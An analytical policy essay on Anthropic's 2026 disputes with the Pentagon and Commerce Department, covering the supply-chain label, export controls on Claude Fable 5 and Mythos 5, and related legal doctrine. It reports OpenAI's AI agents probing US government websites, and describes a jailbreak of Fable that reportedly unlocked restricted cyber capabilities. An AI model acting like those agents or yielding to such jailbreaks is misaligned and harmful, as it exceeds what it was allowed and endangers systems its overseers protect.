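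This closely resembles the description of Claude that Judge Katsas quoted against Anthropic in September. OpenAI trains a model to follow principles that make it refuse some tasks. If this training is "manipulation" under Section 4713, OpenAI does it too, and OpenAI says it did not remove the safety training for the military. The government can distinguish the companies by pointing to Anthropic's refusal to sign, but that argument concerns what a company might do with its control, and both companies have that control.

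On July 8, OpenAI published principles for its government work, including its existing contract with DoW (*Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, 2026). In them, OpenAI warned that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power, and that people who are supposed to check an AI system may defer to it, lack the time to assess its output, or be unable to intervene. Amodei had made similar arguments about democratic governments abusing AI. OpenAI also reserved the right to narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a partner persistently departed from the principles.

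The principles are looser on weapons than the February red line. OpenAI wrote that "appropriate human judgment" requires people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits of a system's use, but not to decide on every action it takes. Targeting is therefore "not categorically disallowed", though it calls for extra scrutiny. Under this standard, a weapon could presumably pick out and strike individual targets within boundaries that a commander had set beforehand, so OpenAI might permit some weapons that Amodei would exclude.

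OpenAI maintains that its February restrictions are consistent with the principles. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late November that the July principles bar the military from using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". That wording comes from OpenAI's summary of its contract, and the principles themselves are less restrictive.

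### Was there a label for OpenAI?

*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that DoW approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on August 31, after months of security testing. Testing a product before relying on it is an example of a milder measure than a security label.

In September the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had probed US government websites. This was something a supplier's models had actually done to the government, whereas the case against Anthropic rested mostly on what the company might do. It is unclear whether any official then proposed a supply chain label for OpenAI. The August approval came before the disclosure, so it is weak evidence of how DoW reacted. A comparison would also have to account for intent, since an agent that gets out of control is a different problem from a company that plans sabotage.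 Intent matters less under the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, which does not require bad intent, although the majority still tied the risk to a supplier's control over its product.

### Congress and the civilian agencies

Congress had stalled on rules for military AI by April 29, Axios reported. Outside groups hoped the dispute would help them get safeguards into the annual defense policy bill. Warren's July letter, like one she had sent Hegseth in March about the label on Anthropic, only requested information. OpenAI said in July that it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such legislation would meet part of the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic, because elected lawmakers would set the limits instead of a vendor, but it would not limit the government's power to label a supplier.

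The White House already has a rule on AI contracts for agencies generally, but it covers political bias, not lawful use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in December 2025 to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires language models to answer factual questions truthfully and not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that DoW sent its buyers standard contract language to enforce these principles on October 20, 2026. The rule does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable.

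The rule gives agencies another way to deal with restrictions a supplier builds into a model. Agencies can require a vendor that resells someone else's model to disclose the filters, instructions and extra training it has added. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default, but the rule does not require the agency's other contractors to stop using the product.

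Civilian agencies have meanwhile gone back to buying Claude. The General Services Administration dropped it on the evening of Trump's order but announced a new agreement with Anthropic on October 27, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Agencies in all three branches of the federal government, and state and local governments, get a 40 percent discount on usage. Anthropic says weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, though nobody has independently verified the figure.

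## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5: models their maker called dangerous

Four months before the GSA agreement, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. On June 12, 2026, the department told the company to get a license before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, both released on June 9. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off everyone. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Commerce had acted because officials thought the limits on Fable were too easy to get around, whereas the Pentagon had complained that Anthropic put too many limits on Claude.

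### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Anthropic announced an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. It considered the model too good at finding software security flaws to release to the public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Someone who finds a flaw can either repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to select companies, through a program called Project Glasswing, to give them time to strengthen their defenses, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

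Outsiders got past these limits in April, using information from a data breach to reach the restricted model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Separately, around the start of June, the White House threatened Anthropic with export controls, saying the company had given Mythos to a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing a threat, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

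Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strict safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks them, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted organizations. Anthropic therefore regarded both hacking and biological misuse as dangers, but officials' known objections in June were about hacking.

Fable's safety therefore depended on its safeguards. People can sometimes bypass such safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which yield some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. It said that nobody could yet prevent all jailbreaks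 and that it had warned of this at launch. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them very expensive to find, and to catch attackers through monitoring. It also kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate.

Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

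### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Fable had been public for two days when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon researchers had written a report on how they jailbroke Fable and gained access to some of Mythos's capabilities. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

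Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The software developer Simon Willison had a script messaging Fable every minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time (Willison, 2026).

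Anthropic had shut off a commercial model for every customer in under five hours. This shutdown followed a government order, unlike the wartime shutdown Michael had warned of, and the company publicly disagreed with the order.

The two sides dispute whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and the administration's former "AI czar", wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to repair the safeguards or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

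Anthropic and officials also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic had shared the report with her. Officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026).

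Running the same requests on several companies' models would do much to settle this. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the ability that worried officials was unique to one model, whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard, and, if so, what the results were (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

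The timing of Fable's release also irritated the government. On June 2 Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary 30-day process for reviewing the most advanced models with the government. Anthropic released Fable a week later, and officials told Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the order. Anthropic's side says it notified the government of the launch several times and received explicit approval. If that is true, officials had a chance to object before hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

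### The license requirement

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, privately tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The letter required a license to send the models to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

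Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, Section 4817 of Title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, an export regulation, lets BIS require a license when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground fits poorly, because the regulation concerns a defined group of countries, while the letter covered citizens of every country, including US allies. A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to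 cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government's best answer depends on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability this way, giving it access starts to look like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to Claude. The essay still finds the argument weak, because existing rules do not count potential access to a technology as releasing it.

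Commerce did not consult other agencies through a formal review, and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The four House members had also asked about this, citing a provision of Section 4817 that they read as requiring an interagency process and public notice. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

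### Sacks and the "cyberweapon"

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in a story the Miami Herald carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he cited a risk of foreign military intelligence services using the models. Both can be true, since Lutnick repeated the risk named in the regulation without explaining how Fable created it. Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review both analyzed the letter, and neither mentions any reference in it to Anthropic's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) or to its other warnings.

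Sacks cited the warnings the next day. In his post, reproduced on the blog page *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon" and had asked the government to regulate it. He concluded that fixing any vulnerability, "big or small", was Anthropic's responsibility. He was describing conversations with people inside and outside the government and had not signed the order, so his post is better evidence of how the administration's allies defended the order than of why Commerce issued it.

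His argument is partly fair. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and Fable was the same model with safeguards added. A company that says this should expect close questions about whether the safeguards work. The warning is also good evidence of what an attacker might gain if the safeguards failed completely.

But it does not show that Amazon's researchers had made them fail. "Big or small" ignores the difference between a jailbreak that turns up a few known bugs and one that turns Fable into Mythos. Officials could find out which they had only by testing. Anthropic's call for regulation was also more specific than Sacks suggested. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. A confidential letter that left out the details of the concern did not provide that process.

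One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* that Anthropic had invited this scrutiny "by loudly flagging Mythos's cyber capabilities". The warnings probably drew attention to the model, but Amazon's report was the immediate trigger. The administration also had reasons unrelated to the warnings, reportedly including concern about unauthorized Chinese access (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak.

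### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models in a letter to Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who had reportedly taken over the talks from Amodei.

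| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Open to the public | A small group of trusted organizations |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | US organizations approved by Commerce |
| From July 1 | Open to the public again | A vetted group of US organizations |

Before it restored Fable, Anthropic added a classifier to block attempts to write code that exploits flaws (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). Sacks had said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, and Commerce did lift them after a change of that kind. This is evidence that officials meant what they said about the risk, because if it had been a pretext, the controls would more likely have stayed in place after the fix.

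Other evidence suggests that officials were annoyed with Anthropic. An administration official told Axios, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic could not make its models jailbreak-proof, the answer might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Both remarks were anonymous and the second was only a suggestion, but officials who thought a model could help foreign spies would not normally accept a change of attitude as a solution.

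### Who in the government got Mythos

The Pentagon's label remained in force under Section 4713 throughout these events. The White House talks with Anthropic about Mythos covered "an array of sensitive contexts", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In August the court described the talks as still under way, but it relied on a sworn declaration that Anthropic had filed with its motion, before the later briefs. The declaration is therefore better evidence of talks in the spring or early summer than in August.

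Some agencies apparently did more than talk. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the organizations that regained Mythos 5 on June 26 included government agencies as well as companies, but does not name them. It is unclear whether the Pentagon was among them. Axios reported a planned meeting with the CIA to discuss the June executive order, but this does not show that the agency wanted the model.

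None of this broke the law, because the label does not bind other agencies and Lin had suspended Trump's wider order.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

An administration official told Axios in June that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. Any model at or above that level, the official said, would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched its next models, including GPT-5.6. It had shown the government what they could do and, at the government's request, released them first to "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said such oversight should not become the long-term default.

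The government also slowed down OpenAI, which weakens the claim that it cared only about Anthropic's models. But it only asked OpenAI, before launch, whereas it sent Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties after launch. The government can say it had no time for a gentler approach once Fable was public, but Anthropic says officials knew about the launch beforehand.

In September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety rules. By the test the official described in June, Astra should have needed the administration's approval. It is unclear whether officials imposed conditions on Astra, or whether they relied on OpenAI's own description of the danger in deciding what to do.

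### Inconsistent agencies or different risks

These decisions can look incoherent. In March the Pentagon called Anthropic a danger because Claude might refuse too much, but in June Commerce restricted Fable because it might not refuse enough. The Pentagon described Anthropic as a hostile party, while other officials approved Mythos for critical organizations and discussed using it themselves.

The Pentagon's and Commerce's positions on refusals mostly do not conflict. Governments routinely want their own forces to have equipment, such as weapons, with few restrictions while keeping it from foreigners and the general public. The Pentagon was asking whether Claude would work for its own officers, and Commerce was asking who else could use Fable. Anthropic already sells different versions of Claude to different customers, so it could in principle satisfy both.

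Both Sacks and a White House official denied any link between the two disputes. The legal grounds may be unrelated, but Anthropic's reputation from the Pentagon dispute evidently persisted into June. The official who said "They screwed us" also told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that some colleagues had argued for giving it another chance.

Different risks cannot explain the disagreement over whether to trust Anthropic. If Michael was right that Anthropic might secretly train something harmful into its next model, Mythos was the kind of model to fear, and it was more powerful than the Claude he had written about. An agency that believed him should have kept Mythos away from critical infrastructure and sensitive government work. In its June 26 letter, Commerce credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and let organizations in those areas have the model. Officials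 could reasonably disagree about the company, but the White House and Commerce had evidently not adopted the Pentagon's view of it.

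## When a firm's safety statements can count against it

Anthropic's own statements counted against it in both of its 2026 disputes with the government. Judge Katsas relied partly on the company's description of how it trains Claude when he upheld the Pentagon's label, and David Sacks cited its warnings about Mythos to defend the export controls. Officials can fairly use some such statements to decide what to buy or restrict, but they learn little from others except that the company disagrees with them.

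### Four kinds of statement

The safety language in these disputes falls into four kinds.

| Kind | Example from Anthropic | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | The ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Jobs for which the customer cannot count on Claude | Secret interference |
| Admission of unreliability | Claude cannot yet run autonomous weapons safely | Where Claude may fail | The company's motives |
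| General warning about AI | Amodei's essay on "AI-enabled totalitarianism" | What the company's leaders believe | A fault in a particular model |
| Criticism of the government | Amodei's message to staff calling much of what DoW and OpenAI said "straight up lies" | Bad relations | A plan to sabotage anything |

A restriction on use can also admit a weakness, as Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons does. Users of Claude agree not to use it for "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The surveillance ban rests more on political conviction, although Anthropic also gave technical reasons for it.

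The government had heard the general warnings long before the dispute. In September 2025 Amodei told an audience in Washington that the United States had to beat China at AI but "not destroy ourselves in the process", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC*. Anthropic was then offering Claude to federal agencies for $1 a year, and its head of sales described the company's work with the Pentagon's AI office at the same event. DoW kept buying, so such warnings evidently did not alarm it then.

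### Evidence and punishment

The First Amendment does not stop the government from using what people say as evidence. The leading case is *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). Todd Mitchell, a young Black man, had been discussing a scene from the film *Mississippi Burning* with friends when he urged them to attack a white boy walking by. They beat the boy into a coma. The maximum sentence for the battery was two years, but Wisconsin law raised it to seven when the attacker chose his victim by race. Mitchell got four years and argued that the state was punishing his opinions.

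The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mitchell, holding that the First Amendment allows "the evidentiary use of speech" to prove a crime or the motive for it. His words were evidence of why he had picked that boy, and the reason mattered under the law.

A year earlier, in *Dawson v. Delaware*, the Court had set a limit. Prosecutors had told a sentencing jury that a murderer belonged to the Aryan Brotherhood, a racist prison gang. The Court held that this violated the First Amendment, because the gang had nothing to do with the murder and the evidence proved only that the man held repugnant beliefs.

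Together, the two cases let officials use a statement to prove a legally relevant fact, but not merely to show that the speaker has the wrong opinions. For example, suppose a locksmith tells a newspaper that he keeps a copy of every key he cuts. The Constitution protects the remark, but a city can still stop hiring him to fit the locks at its police stations, because it would do the same if an inspector had found the keys in a drawer.

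The inspector's discovery suggests a test for safety statements, which is whether officials would have reacted the same way if they had learned the same fact from another source. If DoW's testers had found that Claude refuses to sort intercepted messages, the department would have had the same problem as if Anthropic had announced it. But Amodei's criticism of DoW revealed no fact about Claude that testers could have found, so punishing a company for such criticism cannot be a reaction to its product.

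*Mitchell* differs from Anthropic's case in one way that favors the company. Mitchell's friends had already beaten the boy, and his words served only to explain the attack. Anthropic had not sabotaged anything, so its words had to support a prediction. Agencies that buy weapons have to make predictions, and they should not have to wait for a disaster. But the less other evidence an agency has, the more carefully it should explain why the words indicate a danger.

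Some of Anthropic's supporters wanted a much broader rule. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other organizations in a friend-of-the-court brief, a filing by outsiders who want to influence a case. The groups argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) that Claude's safeguards are protected speech. People at Anthropic chose the values they trained into Claude, so the groups compared its answers to the choices of a newspaper's editors. They relied mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of posts as expression. On their theory, DoW was demanding that Anthropic say things it did not believe.

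The theory has two problems. First, DoW had asked Anthropic to drop a contract term that, according to Anthropic, had no technical effect on Claude Gov. Signing would have changed what DoW could lawfully ask Claude to do, but not what Anthropic had trained it to say. Second, the theory helps the other side, because if Claude's refusals express Anthropic's convictions, a military that installs Claude is installing those convictions, which is close to what Katsas held against the company.

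The groups had a stronger case about Anthropic's public explanations of its limits. In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the civil liberties organizations ACLU and CDT told the D.C. Circuit that they wanted to explain the speech at issue by describing how much data on Americans the government holds, what AI could do with it, and why existing law does not prevent abuse. That makes it hard to dismiss Anthropic's statements on surveillance as mere bargaining over a contract, but it does not show that DoW had to accept the contract term.

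### How judges look for a pretext

An agency can quote a company accurately and still have acted for some other reason. The Supreme Court's most thorough recent discussion of this problem is in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the next census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, before anyone mentioned voting rights. His staff had looked for an agency that would request it, and the Justice Department did so only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. The department then declined to discuss whether other data would serve it better.

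Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Ross had the legal power to ask the question, that officials may arrive with preferences, and that a court can uphold a decision even if officials also had unstated reasons for it. But he concluded, for a 5–4 majority on this point, that the voting rights explanation was "contrived". No single document proved this, but Roberts found that the sequence of events as a whole did not fit the reason Ross had given.

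The comparison with Anthropic is close in one respect, because Hegseth announced the label on a Friday and Michael wrote his memo the following Monday. Seventeen former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, stressed this sequence in October when they asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. "[C]onclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext," they wrote, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They said a proper assessment identifies a specific threat, estimates the consequences, considers alternatives and records the reasoning before anyone acts.

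They overstate what the order of events proves. Under Roberts's approach, an official may decide early and look for legal support afterwards. Hegseth had also been negotiating through Michael since December, so he may have formed a genuine view of the company before anyone wrote it down. The order of events is strong evidence only when the reasons also fail to fit the decision.

The cases can be compared by the order of events and by two signs that the government's stated reason fits its action poorly. The first is that the reason applies equally to companies the government left alone. The second is that officials acted in ways that make little sense if they believed what they said.

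| Decision | Did the reasons come first? | Did they single out the company? | Did officials act as if they believed them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS against Kaspersky, 2017 | Yes, and DHS reconsidered them after the company replied | Largely, because deep access to computers combined with Russian law | Yes, agencies had to begin removal within 90 days |
| Pentagon against Xiaomi, 2021 | Apparently, but Xiaomi learned them only by suing | No | Little evidence either way |
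| Pentagon against Anthropic, March 2026 | No, the memo came three days after the announcement | Only the loss of trust did | Partly; DoW kept using Claude and kept negotiating |
| Commerce against Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, Amazon's report came first | Unknown without tests of rival models | Mostly; Commerce lifted the controls after a fix |

On this comparison, the Pentagon's case against Anthropic looks the most like a pretext, except perhaps for the case against Xiaomi, where the evidence was so thin that Judge Contreras did not need to look for a hidden motive. The Commerce order looks better than its critics suggested. It was clumsy and its legal basis was doubtful, but officials were reacting to a report of a specific weakness.

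The last column contains some new evidence against the Pentagon. The California court cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The agency is part of DoW, which was then telling the D.C. Circuit that Claude was too dangerous to keep. The reports were unconfirmed, and one agency's use of a model for cybersecurity in April does not prove what Hegseth believed in early March. But the government offered Judge Lin no evidence explaining why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

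Judges also disagree about how closely to review such labels. A brief for 149 former federal and state judges argued that ordinary judicial review has no national security exception, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that filed it. That is correct in principle, and the D.C. Circuit did review the label. But deference makes a poor fit harder to prove. A judge who accepts that officials may act on incomplete information about a threat will read a hasty memo as a sign of urgency, while another judge will read it as a sign that officials did not care what it said.

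### The case for using a developer's words

The government's strongest argument concerns limits on use. It does not require anyone at Anthropic to be hostile or dishonest.

A buyer cannot tell how a language model will behave by inspecting it, and cannot test it in every situation, so the developer's account of what it tried to teach the model is among the best evidence available. Anthropic says it trains Claude to respect privacy and political freedom, and Kaplan told the California court that separating Claude from the usage limits would contradict the company's "deeply held values". A military customer can reasonably conclude that Claude may resist some of its orders, and that the next version may resist more if the company's values change.

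Suppose an army unit hires an interpreter who says that he translates everything faithfully except where his conscience forbids it. He may be honest, and he may never have softened a word. But his commander does not speak the language and cannot tell when the exception applies. The commander has learned that he depends on the interpreter's judgment, and it would be absurd to require him to ignore that fact because the interpreter had a right to disclose it.

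The America First Policy Institute based its April brief to the D.C. Circuit on an argument of this sort. O'Neill, its chief legal affairs officer, wrote that once a company is closely involved in military operations, the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as serious supply chain concerns. She objected that Anthropic wanted to be treated as "the future of American power right up until American power asks something of it". This is a fair complaint about a company that sells itself as essential and then sets conditions, but it is mainly about contract terms and doesn't depend on Anthropic's views on the future of AI.

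When it opposed a rehearing in November, the institute also cited those views and Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026).

The best version of this argument is about motive. Most suppliers who dislike how a customer uses their product will complain but still honor the contract. A supplier who sincerely believes that misuse of its product could end democracy, or kill very large numbers of people, has a much stronger reason to break a promise. On this view, the more seriously we take Amodei's warnings, the less we should rely on his assurance that Anthropic will not interfere.

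That is relevant, but it is weak evidence on its own. It suggests a motive but not a means, since the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could alter a deployed Claude. Many of Anthropic's warnings are also about hostile states getting ahead of the United States, which is a reason to help the Pentagon. The leaders of other AI companies have given similar warnings, so if believing that AI is extremely dangerous makes a supplier untrustworthy, the Pentagon would have to buy from people who don't believe it or don't admit it.

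The argument from limits on use holds despite these objections, but it justifies something less severe than a security label. The commander in the example would keep the interpreter away from interrogations or hire a second one to check his work. He would not forbid every army supplier from employing the interpreter. Because the interpreter had described his exception openly, the commander would also know where to be careful.

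### The case against: every developer says the same

Outsiders filed far more briefs for Anthropic than for the government. The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists 15 briefs filed on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit on April 22, by groups ranging from Catholic theologians to trade associations, and one for the government the next day. The count is weak evidence of who was right, because outsiders choose whether to file and many of these filers had an interest in the result. Technology companies, for example, do not want the Pentagon to label them next.

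The most effective objection to using Anthropic's admissions against it is that they also apply to all of its competitors. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests and publishes warnings about them. Employees of Google and OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, told the court that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026). Their statement is nearly identical to Amodei's, and it covers the models that DoW bought instead of Claude.

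The government can answer that the other companies signed, which is true and important but changes the argument. If OpenAI and Anthropic describe their models in much the same way and only Anthropic gets a label, the description did not cause the label. Anthropic differed because it refused a contract term and publicly criticized DoW. DoW could respond to the refusal by taking its business elsewhere, but it could not lawfully punish the criticism. An agency that wants to call the refusal itself a security risk should say so plainly and let a court decide whether the statute covers it, without using the company's research and essays to make the risk look larger.

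Several groups made the related point that the law requires a particular kind of danger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) accepted that DoW's power over its supply chain "deserves serious respect", but argued that Section 4713 defines the risk in technical and operational terms, so an agency should be able to point to something in the product or its delivery. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (TPAF, 2026) objected that the government was imposing conditions that reached outside the contract in dispute, and its director called the treatment of Anthropic "viewpoint discrimination" in *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic*. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim that DoW had acted because of Anthropic's policy views, and the dates support the court on that narrow point.

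The second main argument is about incentives. The 17 former officials wrote that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Judge Henderson had raised a similar worry in her dissent.

Suppose two developers have equally unreliable models, but only one publishes its test results and tells customers which jobs not to use its model for. If officials treat the published results as evidence of risk and infer nothing from the other company's silence, the silent company looks safer. Other developers will notice and publish less, so the Pentagon will know less about the products it buys. That harms the Pentagon as well as free speech.

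American law already limits the use of some evidence to avoid this effect. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person generally cannot prove that a manufacturer was at fault by showing that it later made the product safer, partly because allowing this evidence would discourage repairs. Similarly, pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA program, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally may not use the reports to punish them. In both cases, others can still act on the hazard. A court can consider the repair for other purposes, and the agency can fix a runway that confused a pilot.

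The same division would work fairly well for AI. Officials could use a developer's admissions to decide where a model is safe to use, but would need separate evidence before treating the developer as a threat. Developers would still lose some sales by being honest. The Pentagon would also have to accept the risk that a company's statements might sometimes be the only early sign of real hostility.

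### Has the label silenced anyone?

Nearly all the briefs predicted that the label would make companies or researchers afraid to speak, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A retaliation claim does not require proof that anyone stopped speaking.

The evidence that the label has deterred anyone is thin. Judge Lin wrote, in a heading of the order, that the government's actions "Have Chilled Speech". The Google and OpenAI employees predicted that letting the decision stand would "chill open deliberation in our field", but they did so in a public filing against a government that buys their employers' products.

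Since March, Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept publishing warnings about their own models, and a Google researcher has publicly criticized his employer's Pentagon contract. If the label was meant to quiet the large AI companies, it has not clearly done so.

However, these are the speakers one would least expect to fall silent. The large companies have lawyers, other customers and established habits of publishing safety reports. If a small company deletes a paragraph from its usage policy before bidding on a Pentagon contract, the change is likely to go unnoticed. TechNet and three other trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk, and a company that decides it isn't will rarely announce it.

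There is better evidence that the label has deterred people from dealing with Anthropic. The alarm Lin described among customers would also frighten another company, so it supports the prediction that firms will stay silent but doesn't confirm it.

The label may have affected contracts more than speech. By May, eight other companies had agreed to supply classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fear of being treated like Anthropic could explain this, but so could wanting the business, and xAI had reached its agreement before Hegseth made his threat. To tell which, someone would need to compare drafts of these contracts from before and after February 27 and see whether companies dropped terms they had asked for. Neither the companies nor DoW has published the drafts.

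The defendant in *Mitchell* argued that people would censor their own bigoted remarks for fear that prosecutors might quote them. The Court found this too speculative, because only people who expected to commit a serious crime would have reason to censor themselves. An AI developer has much more reason to worry, because its statements could be used against it after a contract dispute with a customer.

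### From "fear-mongering" to proof of danger

Officials and their allies have also changed their minds about whether Anthropic's warnings are true. In October 2025, after the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend the rules of their industry in their own favor. Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

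Eight months later he argued that Anthropic had to fix any weakness in Fable, however small, citing the company's promotion of Mythos as a "cyberweapon". In 2025 he had treated Anthropic's warnings as a sales tactic, but now he used them to justify holding the company to an extremely strict standard.

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. Clark was writing about AI in general and its future, while Anthropic's statements about Mythos concerned an existing model that others could test. Someone can think the first kind of warning is overblown and the second is accurate. Sacks can also be read as holding Anthropic to its word, whether or not he believed it.

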